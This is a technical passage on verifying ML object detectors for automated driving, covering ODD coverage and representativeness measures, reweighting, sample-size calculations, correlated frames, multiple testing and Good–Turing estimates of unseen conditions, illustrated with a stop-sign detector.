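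The convex hull can greatly overstate how much of the domain a stress set covers. Suppose the team measures fog and light on continuous scales and photographs signs only at the four corners, in thick fog and in clear air, each in darkness and in bright light. The hull of these four points is the whole rectangle, so coverage is 100% even though no image shows intermediate conditions. With six measured conditions, 64 images at the corners would also give 100%. Adding images inside the hull doesn't change the figure, so the team has no reason to fill the middle, where performance can dip. The calculation also becomes very slow with many conditions.

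With spheres, points in the middle do add to the measured coverage. But if the radius is too large, a few images appear to cover everything, and the result can exceed 100%, for example because the spheres extend beyond the limits of the ODD.

A *kernel density estimate* places a smooth bump over each of the *n* points and averages them:

density at *x* = (1/*n*) × [*K*(*x* − *x*₁) + *K*(*x* − *x*₂) + … + *K*(*x* − *x*ₙ)],

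where *K* is the shape of the bump. The result is high where many images lie close together and near zero in a gap. Hirschle and colleagues found this approach the most promising, because it coped better with many dimensions and could show where the gaps were. The width of the bump still needs a justification. With wide bumps, 60 images at 150 to 200 metres of visibility will seem to cover 80 metres too.

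All these measures require a meaningful distance between a condition's values. Visibility has one, but the distance between "minor" and "severe" damage is whatever the team decides.

EASA also mentions *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, so that the points can be plotted along two or three of them. An empty patch in the plot may indicate missing conditions. A plot with no empty patches is weaker evidence of coverage, because projecting the data onto fewer dimensions can hide a gap. For instance, points spread over the surface of a hollow ball look like a filled disc when projected onto a plane.

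### Comparing the data with the expected distribution

Measures of representativeness instead compare the share of images at each level with the share expected from the ODD specification. Three are in common use. In the formulas below, *P* is the expected share of a level, *Q* is its share in the data, and *n* is the number of images.

The *chi-squared* statistic compares counts:

χ² = sum over all levels of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count.

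A test based on it gives a *p-value*, the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the data came from the expected distribution. Analysts usually reject the data if the p-value is below 5%.

*Cramér's V* removes the effect of the number of images. For this kind of comparison, it is

*V* = √(χ² ÷ *n*).

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares shares:

*D* = sum over all levels of *P* × ln(*P* ÷ *Q*).

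Both *V* and *D* are 0 for a perfect match and increase as the distributions differ. *D* becomes infinite if a level that should have some images has none, so Stefani and colleagues replace an empty level's share with one in a million. The replacement value affects *D*. If an ODD has 100 equally likely levels, seven empty ones are enough to push *D* above 0.5, even if the others match.

EASA sets no limits for *V* or *D*. Stefani and colleagues propose their own, which they present as engineering guidance derived from common statistical practice.

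| Rating | *D* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.05 | Under 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05–0.15 | 0.10–0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15–0.30 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30–0.50 | 0.30–0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

To illustrate these ratings, suppose a test set has 10,000 images and the specification predicts fog in 2% of driving, most of it thin.

| | No fog | Low | Medium | High | *D* | *V* |
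|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 9,800 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Set without thick fog | 9,820 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.045 |
| Stress set | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1.27 | 6.8 |

The test set without thick fog rates as excellent on both measures because thick fog accounts for only 0.2% of driving. The stress set fails both by a wide margin, although only it could reveal a weakness in thick fog. A good rating therefore doesn't show that a test set includes the extremes, and a stress set shouldn't be rejected because it rates badly.

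To guard against the missing level, Stefani and colleagues first check that every bin contains at least one data point, and only then consider *D* and *V*. The middle row would fail this check, but adding a single image of thick fog would let it pass.

### Why the chi-squared test failed on large datasets

Stefani and colleagues tried the three measures on two collision-avoidance systems, one vertical and one horizontal, again with 1.97 million rows of simulated data for each. They chose most of the expected distributions by assumption. For example, they expected time to closest approach to be uniformly distributed because the simulator recorded each encounter at regular intervals as that time ran down.

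That parameter was a good test of the measures because its data closely matched the expected distribution by design. The chi-squared test still rejected the match, with a p-value many orders of magnitude below 5% for every number of bins tried.

This is because χ² grows with the number of data points. Suppose two levels should each have half the images, and the real split is 51 to 49. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.4, well below the limit of 3.8 for two levels, so the data pass. With 1.97 million images, χ² is 788 and the data fail, although *V* is 0.02 in both cases. With enough data, the test detects differences too small to matter, so hardly any real dataset would pass.

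The test also requires independent rows, and successive rows from one simulated encounter are not independent, which probably made the rejection more extreme. Frames from one drive past a stop sign are not independent either.

In an earlier report, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied the test to flight data used to predict how long a part will last. According to Stefani and colleagues, the two organizations found that the test could reject data that looked like a good match and that it became unreliable when bins held few data points.

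The test can still help find gaps in coverage. In the fog example, χ² for the set without thick fog is 20, above the limit of 7.8 for four levels, so the test would have rejected a set that scores as excellent on both *D* and *V*. The test is a poor rule for accepting or rejecting a large dataset, but a team can still see which level contributes most to χ², and in this example almost all of it comes from the missing thick fog.

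These are the published results for both systems:

| Parameter | Expected distribution | Bins filled | *D* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | Normal | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | Normal | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
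| Horizontal: bearing | Uniform | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| Horizontal: other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

Four of the eight parameters pass. Relative altitude fails even though its data span 93% of the permitted range and fill 90% of the bins. Most values are within 500 feet of zero, while the expected distribution spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction.

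A bad rating can mean that the data are skewed or that the expected distribution was wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the rating alone. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that real encounters also concentrate at small differences in altitude, so the broad normal distribution they expected was probably wrong.

The published values of *V* also need checking. By the formula, a *V* of 0.0013 over at most 1.97 million rows corresponds to a χ² of about 3, which the test would easily have accepted with 100 bins. The figures for distance are also inconsistent, since a *D* of 0.024 would normally go with a *V* of about 0.2, ten times the value in the table. The researchers may have also divided by the number of bins. If so, the rating for distance would drop from "excellent" to about "moderate" under their limits. Such an error wouldn't affect the argument against the chi-squared test,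 but the inconsistencies are a reason to work through an example before copying the limits for *V*.

The study also compares one parameter at a time. A test set could match the expected shares of fog and darkness exactly and still contain no foggy nights, so the team needs the pair audit as well.

### Counting activity inside the network

All the measures so far describe the images. Testers can also look at what the images do inside the model. In ordinary software, they often record *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. *Neuron coverage* applies the same idea to a neural network, whose neurons are small units that each turn their inputs into one number:

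neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test image ÷ all neurons.

An advantage of neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, is that nobody has to list the operating conditions. If a third of the neurons stay inactive throughout the tests, the network may have learned something that the test images never activated.

However, the comparison with code is weak. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line of code it never runs. A network's answer depends on how strongly many neurons respond together, and counting active neurons one by one does not measure this. If five of ten neurons are active for one image and the other five for another, the two images give 100% neuron coverage but produce only two of the 1,024 possible on-off patterns. Two images can also activate the same neurons with different strengths and receive different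 answers.

High neuron coverage is also easy to reach with the wrong images. As with Sahu and Carlan's generated images, new patterns of activity do not prove that an image belongs in the ODD, so a team that aimed for high coverage could fill its test set with noise.

Even so, the network's representation of the data can include something missing from the list of conditions, like the learned feature that made coverage useful for the rotated digits. Stefani and colleagues note that, with their own method, even spacing across the ODD does not guarantee even spacing inside the model. Very different conditions can produce similar activity inside a network, and nearly identical ones can produce very different activity. The researchers consider the two kinds of coverage complementary.

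The percentage of active neurons therefore does not belong in a safety case as evidence that the test set covers the ODD. Neuron activity is more useful for finding images to examine. The team can pick out groups of images from new recordings whose activity patterns are unlike those from the development data. Somebody then has to look at the images and work out what they have in common. If they all show wet signs reflecting a shop window, for example, the team can add reflections to the table as a seventh dimension and repeat the audit.

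## What the test results show, and how many samples they need

Once a team knows which conditions its images contain, it can run the detector on those images to estimate how often the detector will miss a stop sign in operation. It can also check whether the detector meets its requirement even in the worst conditions that the ODD allows.

The engineers in the stop-sign example need both kinds of test set. They need a representative set to check that the detector stays within their limit on misses per 1,000 miles, and a stress set to check that it keeps its score over every range in the table, as they also require.

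### The dispute over representative data

Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a team can report a valid accuracy only if its test cases occur in the same proportions as in operation. In his example, two testers each choose 1,000 pictures to test a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs.

| | Dogs | Cats | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
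| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers scored every picture correctly, but neither average is the accuracy that a customer in Germany would get. Wiesbrock makes the same objection to covering arrays and other combinatorial selections. These selections include common and rare combinations about equally often, so the average accuracy over them is not the accuracy in any real place.

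Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) describe two experiments in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*. The first tested an object detector on photographs from COCO, a large public collection. They chose some test sets so that every pair, triple or four-way combination of labels appeared, and drew others of the same size at random. The stricter the combinatorial rule, the less the chosen photographs resembled the original data. They concluded that sets chosen by combination cannot reproduce the accuracy a developer reports.

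The second experiment used PETA, a collection of pedestrian images with labels such as age and clothing. The developer's accuracy figure was about 0.955. Test sets that gave every label equal weight produced results significantly different from that figure. Sets that followed the frequency of each label came closer, whether those frequencies were taken from PETA or estimated by the experimenters. Sets that also followed the estimated dependencies between labels came closer still. Grube, Massah and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* that the make-up of a test set significantly influences the result.

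These experiments support Wiesbrock on the first question but provide little evidence on the second. They take the developer's figure as correct and draw the PETA test sets from the training data. A sample with the same proportions as a dataset should reproduce that dataset's average. Neither experiment measured how well the different test sets revealed a weakness in a rare condition.

Paterson and colleagues take the opposite view and accept verification data that are unbalanced, incomplete and over-represent problem cases. Sahu and Carlan add a practical reason: nobody can collect enough data to measure a failure rate meaningfully over every real-world situation. They would rather use a limited test set and make sure it covers the critical inputs.

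Wiesbrock also accepts that an average can hide an unacceptable result, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. He imagines a train that may fail to detect a person on the track in at most 1 case in 100 million. It fails to detect people with light skin in 1 case in 10 billion and people with dark skin in 2 in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the failure rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock therefore wants proof for each group separately, and says the same method works for any fixed condition.

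His reason in this case is ethical and legal, but the same arithmetic applies to fog. If a requirement must hold in every allowed condition, the team has to test each condition separately, however common it is. If the requirement limits misses per 1,000 miles, the team needs to know how often each condition occurs. A combinatorial test set can support a claim that a requirement holds in every condition, but the team should never report the set's unweighted average as the detector's accuracy.

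### Modelling how often conditions occur

Drawing representative test cases requires an estimate of how common each combination is. Wiesbrock uses a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON, for this. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur in an ODD, with their properties and relations. It divides all possible situations into classes, like the cells of the stop-sign table, and a PEON adds a probability for each class.

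Nobody could estimate 1,728 probabilities one by one, so the modeller works in steps:

1. Give the share of each level on its own, for example fog in 2% of driving.
2. Describe the dependencies as simple rules, such as "snow falls only when it is cold" or "faster railway lines have gentler curves".
3. Let an algorithm find joint probabilities that keep the individual shares and follow the rules as closely as possible.
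4. Draw test cases at random from the result.

For the stop-sign table, the first step takes 21 shares. The rules matter most for hard combinations such as fog at night.

As with the levels of fog, the model should be equally likely to fail anywhere within a class. Wiesbrock concedes that a team can hardly achieve this systematically, and advises making the classes as fine as possible.

### Reweighting a stress set

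A team with a stress set can still estimate the overall failure rate if it knows the frequencies. It multiplies the failure rate *p* in each cell by the share *w* of operation that falls in that cell, and adds the results:

overall failure rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Both of Wiesbrock's testers could have reached 90.7% in this way. In the earlier stop-sign example, the system scored 79% on equal numbers of ordinary and hard images. The same results give 97.99% when the hard images are weighted by a frequency of 2 in 10,000.

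Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few images may have to represent a large part of operation. The first tester has only 100 dog pictures to represent 43% of the pictures in operation. His reweighted result has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a representative set of 1,000, so his 1,000 pictures give about the same precision as 340 representative ones. Wiesbrock warns that reweighting also changes the statistical significance of a result, so the team has to recalculate the significance.

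The images within each cell also have to resemble those seen in operation. Suppose 50% of the foggy images in a stress set show half-hidden signs, but only 4% of signs on the road are half hidden. If the team weights the results only by how common fog is, it will overstate the failure rate in fog.

To make the weighted result as precise as possible, a team can use *Neyman allocation*, which gives each cell a number of images proportional to *w*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend it, although their printed formula leaves out the square root. For a detector that fails on 2% of ordinary images and 40% of hard ones, this rule would assign 7 of 10,000 images to the hard condition, compared with 2 in a random set. Seven images are still too few to judge how the detector performs in the hard condition, even though this plan is the best one for measuring the overall failure rate.

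*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method for finding failures and estimating accuracy with the same images. DeepEST selects images to label from a large unlabelled collection recorded in operation. It favours images the model is likely to get wrong, for instance those where the model has low confidence in its answer or those that differ from the training data. It picks about a fifth of the images at random, in case those clues are misleading, then corrects the accuracy estimate to account for favouring some images over others.

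A simpler version shows why the correction works. Suppose a team has 10,000 recorded images, and the detector is unsure about 1,000 of them. The team labels 500 of these and finds 100 failures, then labels 500 of the other 9,000 and finds 5. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the images gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%. A random sample of 1,000 would have given about the same estimate, but only about 29 failures to learn from instead of 105.

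In experiments with four networks and three datasets, DeepEST's estimates were about as precise as those of existing methods, and often more precise, and it found 5 to 30 times as many failures. *DeepSample* (2024) extends the idea to a family of methods that use different clues and ways of dividing the data. All these methods choose from existing recordings, so they can't find a failure in fog that nobody recorded.

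### When the frequencies are guesses

The weighted rate is accurate only if its weights match how often each condition occurs in service. In this invented example, a team guesses how common three conditions are, but the car then goes into service in a town with more fog and longer winter nights than the team assumed.

| Conditions | Failure rate | Guessed share | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no fog | 1% | 73% | 60% |
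| Night, no fog | 6% | 25% | 35% |
| Fog | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| **Overall** | | **2.6%** | **3.7%** |

The same detector meets a 3% limit with the guessed shares and exceeds it with the real ones. Guerriero and colleagues describe the same risk for any test that imitates expected use. If conditions drift after release, real accuracy may be much lower than the estimate.

A team can deal with this by calculating the overall rate for several plausible sets of frequencies and reporting the range. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) goes further by carrying the uncertainty in both the frequencies and the failure rates through to the final figure. Its cells are tiny regions of the model's input, and an example with only two input dimensions has 62,500 of them.

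For images, there are too many such cells to test them all. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) proposes ranking the cells by frequency and testing only those that account for most of operation. This is reasonable for estimating the overall rate. But a team that tested only the most common cells, covering 99% of operation, could leave out every half-hidden sign in fog, since these make up 0.08% of images at the rates assumed earlier.

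If the team knows nothing about how often each condition occurs, it can say only that the overall failure rate lies between the lowest and highest rates in the table, 1% and 20%. The result for the worst condition doesn't depend on these frequencies, which is a strong reason to report it even when the main requirement is an overall rate.

### How many images one cell needs

Suppose the team wants to show that the detector finds the sign in at least 95% of images in one cell, such as thick fog at night with a half-hidden sign. If the true figure were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* independent images all passing would be 0.95^*n*. The team wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that a detector at or below the threshold seldom passes:

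0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The test therefore needs 59 images with no failures. This result is usually called "95% correct with 95% confidence". The 95% confidence means that a detector that is correct on exactly 95% of images would pass the test less than one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this detector meets the requirement.

For all 1,728 cells, the team needs 59 × 1,728 = 101,952 images. Most of them would have to show combinations that are very hard to find.

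The calculation needs a pass or fail for each image. It therefore suits the original requirement to find signs in 95% of frames, but not the requirement for a mean average precision of 0.90, which is a score for a whole set of images.

The *rule of three* is a quick way to do the same calculation for other failure rates. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The limit is therefore about 10% after 30 images, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

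A team that cannot fill every cell can make a weaker claim about pairs of conditions. Covering every pair takes at least 16 test cases, so testing each pair with 59 images takes at least 16 × 59 = 944 images. Testing every triple the same way takes at least 64 × 59 = 3,776 images. One bad cell within a pair or triple can still go unnoticed.

### Allowing some failures

If the test requires 59 successes out of 59, even a detector that finds 99% of signs will fail almost half the time. The team can allow some failures if it tests more images. Each row of this table gives the same protection against passing a detector that finds only 95% of signs.

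| Failures allowed | Images per cell | Images for 1,728 cells | Chance that a 98% detector passes | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 101,952 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 160,704 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 214,272 | 55% | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 359,424 | 76% | 98% |

The team has to choose a row before testing. Suppose it tests 59 images, sees one failure, and then decides to test another 34 and allow one failure in total. This gives a detector at the threshold a second way to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it again.

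Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning such a test. If *p* is the failure rate the team expects and *p*₀ is the highest it can accept, the number of images is at least

(*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² ÷ (*p* − *p*₀)².

The values of *z* come from the normal distribution and depend on the risks the team accepts. *z*₁ is 0.84 for a 20% risk of rejecting a good detector, and *z*₂ is 1.645 for a 5% risk of accepting a detector whose failure rate is at the limit. With an expected failure rate of 2.5% and a limit of 5%, the team needs 384 images.

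The number of tests needed rises steeply as the two rates get closer. Wiesbrock and Großmann consider a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. Even with a 20% risk of either error, the developer needs 9,326 tests with at most 513 failures. Doing this in every stop-sign cell would take 16 million images, which they agree is excessive.

### Why frames from one drive count for less

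All these numbers are valid only if the images are independent, and the 170 or so pictures that the camera takes of each sign as the car approaches are not. Suppose the detector misses one sign in ten completely, perhaps because of the background, and finds the rest in every frame. If a team films one sign and the detector finds it in all 170 frames, the rule of three seems to show a failure rate below 2%, although the true rate is 10%. Nine out of ten signs would give the same misleading result.

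The *effective sample size* is the number of independent images that would give an equally precise average. For *n* images in groups of *m*, such as *m* frames of each sign, it is

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the *intraclass correlation*. This is 0 if frames of the same sign are no more alike than frames of different signs, and 1 if every frame of a sign gives the same result.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) applies this correction to a benchmark for recognising what drones intend to do. Its 176 sequences come from 22 flight programs, each rendered eight times. For one measured quantity, the correlation between renderings of the same program was 0.680, so the 176 sequences were equivalent to only 30.6 independent ones. For another, the correlation was 0.826 and the equivalent number was 26.0.

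If the correlation between frames of a stop sign were 0.5, all 170 frames would give about as much information as two independent images. It is simpler to film 59 signs and pick one frame at random from each. Even these frames are not fully independent if the team films every sign on one foggy morning, so the team should spread the filming over several days and places.

A team that wants to use all its frames can calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for 6,019 frames from only 150 scenes, each about 20 seconds long. The researchers drew 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, and calculated the score from all the frames in those scenes. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the scores. This doesn't work for a cell with no failures, because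 every resample would also have none. For such a cell, the team should use the rule of three and count signs instead of frames.

### Testing many cells at once

With 1,728 cells, some will pass by luck. Suppose the detector finds exactly 95% of signs in every cell, which is the threshold. In a test at the 5% level, each cell has a 5% chance of passing, so about 86 will pass even though the detector performs no better in them than in the other 1,642.

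A good detector can also fail in some cells by chance. One that finds 99% of signs in every cell would still miss at least one of the 59 test signs in each of about 770 cells. Developers who treated each of those cells as a separate weakness would waste a lot of time.

The lucky passes do little harm if the team approves the detector only when every cell passes. A detector with one bad cell is then approved only if that cell passes, which has at most a 5% chance. But if the team restricts the ODD to the cells that passed, it may approve all 86.

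The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each cell then needs 204 images without a failure instead of 59, or 352,512 in total. Retesting only the cells that passed, with new images, takes fewer images. Of 86 cells that passed by luck, only about four would pass again. The cells most likely to pass by luck are also close to the threshold. A cell in which the detector finds 90% of signs has only a 0.2% chance of passing 59 images without a failure.

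Such corrections increase sample sizes that are already enormous when the acceptable failure rate is very low. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that it would take at least 15 billion frames to show that two perception systems backing each other up outperform human drivers, even if the systems' errors were almost uncorrelated. Testing each system on its own data, with a Bonferroni correction, raises this to 36.9 billion.

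### What an average over the cells hides

The team could average over all the cells instead of testing each one separately, but it would learn almost nothing about any one cell. If the detector finds 98% of signs everywhere except in one cell, where it finds none, the average over 1,728 equally weighted cells falls by less than 0.06 percentage points. Even if the detector missed every sign in 52 cells, the average would still be 95%.

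Separate results can also mislead readers who see only the percentages. *The missing link* (2021) estimates how often a perception component misperceives a car ahead.

| Scene | Frames | Measured rate | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% |

The component seems to do better in crowded scenes, but its failure rate there could be as high as 11%. The limits match the formula for independent frames, so the real uncertainty is greater if several frames came from the same drive.

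### A format for reporting the results

To answer both questions, a report needs the results for each condition as well as the overall rate. In this invented example, the team tested one random frame from each of 1,060 signs. It used the illustrative frequencies for fog and darkness, and within each row the other conditions occur in their usual proportions.

| Conditions | Assumed share of operation | Signs found | 95% lower limit | Against the 95% requirement |
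|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no fog | 73.5% | 594 of 600 (99%) | 98% | Met |
| Night, no fog | 24.5% | 290 of 300 (97%) | 94% | Not yet shown |
| Fog by day | 1.5% | 88 of 100 (88%) | 81% | Failed |
| Fog at night | 0.5% | 39 of 60 (65%) | 54% | Failed |
| **Overall, weighted** | **100%** | **98.1%** | **97.4%** | **Met** |

The overall rate meets the requirement even though the detector misses a third of signs on foggy nights. The second row is inconclusive because, although the detector found 97% of the signs, the team needs to test more signs to rule out a true rate below 95%.

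Around such a table, the report should give:

- **The overall weighted rate**, with its interval, the source of the frequencies and the effect of changing them. If fog were three times as common, the rate here would fall from 98.1% to 97.4%.
- **The worst cells**, ranked by their lower limits, so that a cell with three successes out of three does not look safe. The list should go down to full combinations wherever there are enough images.
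- **The number of independent signs or drives** behind every figure, as well as the number of frames.
- **The rules set before testing**, including the levels, the number of images, the failures allowed and any correction for testing many cells.
- **The empty cells**, listed by name with their estimated share of operation. If they account for 0.3% of operation, the overall rate could be up to 0.3 percentage points lower, even if the detector fails in all of them. For the second question there is no such limit, and the report should record those cells as untested.

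## Why full coverage does not establish safety

Suppose the stop-sign team has no empty cells left to report. Each of the 1,728 combinations in its table has images of 59 different signs, and the detector found every one. The team would like to conclude that the detector is safe throughout its ODD. That follows only if five other things are true:

1. The table lists every condition that affects the detector, over the full range that the ODD allows.
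2. The detector behaves the same way throughout each cell, so the tested images can stand for all the others.
3. The images look as they would through the car's camera, and their labels are correct.
4. A detector that meets its requirement makes the car safe enough.
5. The car drives itself only in the conditions that the table describes.

Coverage of 100% shows only that no cell in the table is empty. It is not evidence for any of these premises, so the team has to support each one in some other way. The hardest to support are that the table is complete and that its cells are uniform.

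### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage is a fraction whose denominator comes from the team's own description of the conditions. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) measures the coverage of test drives by dividing the number of scenario classes observed by the number that the classifier models, so a class that nobody modelled can't lower the result.

Suppose none of the stop-sign images was taken through a dirty windscreen. The table has no feature for dirt, so coverage is still 100%. If the team adds "dirt on the windscreen" as a feature with two levels, the table doubles to 3,456 cells. Half of them are empty, so coverage drops to 50%, even though the images and the detector have not changed.

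In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear such clothes. A team that lists "rain" as an operating condition will probably think of water in the air and on the lens, and may not think of raincoats.

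*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to methods that describe traffic with predefined tags. These methods depend on expert knowledge and can't detect a kind of scenario that the tags leave out.

Ryan and McDermid take the objection further. They argue that the domain people describe differs fundamentally from the one the model works in, because a network processes arrays of numbers rather than concepts such as fog or rain. More data and more edge cases would at best fix a few failures, and could create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find out where it works, then design the rest of the system to allow for where it doesn't. They admit that they don't know how feasible this is, so for now it is a research proposal and can't replace a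 team's table.

The best reply is that the list need not be complete. An unlisted condition matters only if the car meets it, and any condition that months of recordings and a panel of experts all missed is presumably rare. The remaining risk may be acceptable if the combined probability of these conditions is low enough, which depends on how many there are.

### Why many rare conditions can be worse than a few

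*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
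| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Far more, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

The two cars have the same safety record before any fixes. Testing then removes nearly all the danger from the first car, but fixing about 1,000 separate problems makes the second only 1% safer. The second car's developers would have to drive about 300 billion miles to see 95% of the kinds of problem even once.

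The second world has a *heavy tail*: there are so many different rare events that their combined risk stays large. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that, in that case, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety.

Koopman's numbers are hypothetical, and his slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". There is some evidence for a heavy tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, found that a power law describes the rare behaviour of both human-driven and automated vehicles. Under a power law, extreme events become rarer much more slowly than under a bell curve. But their finding concerns how vehicles move, not how many kinds of scene confuse a detector.

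In his more recent essay, Koopman argues that the industry has already conceded the point. Companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and still rely on remote staff to help the cars when the software's output is uncertain. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how heavy the tail is.

A team can also reduce the variety of rare events a system will meet by narrowing its operational design domain (ODD). A vehicle confined to a military base, for example, will meet far fewer kinds of surprise than a robotaxi in a large city. Koopman's argument therefore applies much more strongly to a broad ODD than to a narrow one.

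### Estimating the chance of a new condition

The team can get some idea of which of Koopman's two worlds it is in by counting how many surprises in the test drive are of a kind that occurs more than once. In the first world nearly all of them are, while in the second about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind.

*Good–Turing estimation*, named after the statisticians' wartime work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, turns this into a number. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning. If *n* independent observations include *f*₁ kinds that appeared exactly once, then

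chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*.

In the second world this gives 990 ÷ 1,000 = 99%, which is correct because testing has revealed only 1% of the equally common kinds.

The share of observations whose kind appears only once in a sample estimates how often something new turns up. If we remove one observation from the sample, it would have counted as new to the rest exactly when no other observation is of its kind.

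The algebra is short. A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* observations with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *n* gives

sum over all kinds of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1),

which is the chance that one more observation is new after *n* − 1 others. *Forking* (2026) states this as an exact identity for the average. The estimate is therefore right on average for a sample with one observation fewer, a negligible difference when *n* is 1,000.

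In an invented example, the stop-sign team logs 1,000 signs on randomly chosen drives, notes everything unusual about each, and sorts them into kinds.

| How often the kind appeared | Kinds | Signs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times or more | 35 | 890 |
| 2 to 4 times | 25 | 70 |
| Once | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **100** | **1,000** |

The estimated chance that the next sign is of a new kind is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. A car that passes 5,000 stop signs a year would encounter about 200 of them in conditions that the log doesn't contain.

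Many of those 200 may be easy. If the detector finds 99% of signs in the known conditions and, in the worst case, none in the new ones, it still finds 0.96 × 99% = 95.04% overall. That would just meet an overall requirement of 95%, but it would fail a requirement that must hold in every condition.

The method needs a random sample of operation, not a stress set. The team must also count signs instead of frames, because many frames of one unusual sign would make that kind of sign look common and push the estimate towards zero.

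A log may still be missing some kinds even if the Good-Turing estimate of their combined probability is zero. A kind that occurs at one sign in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 1,000 signs. For teams that want a guarantee, *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) derives the estimator's largest possible mean squared error for a given sample size and number of possible kinds.

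The result also depends on how finely the team divides the conditions into states. Pal and colleagues measured the share of data in states with too few samples, which they call *blind-spot mass*. They divided data from wearable motion sensors first into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and then into 78 that also included the intensity of movement. Blind-spot mass increased as the division became finer. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five samples, and the figure was similar for records of 275 hospital admissions.

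That 95% is less alarming than it looks, because dividing the operating conditions into fine enough states makes almost every sample unique. However, Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the samples as its probability. A state that never appeared therefore has a probability of zero, and their measured figures leave it out.

If the stop-sign log records only the six features in the table, Good–Turing estimates the chance of seeing a new *combination* of those features, but it can't reveal a seventh feature. Free-form notes help reveal missing features, and so does grouping the data automatically. Roßberg and colleagues trained a network to group recordings of motorway traffic on its own, then asked how many recordings a team needs before an unknown category would have turned up.

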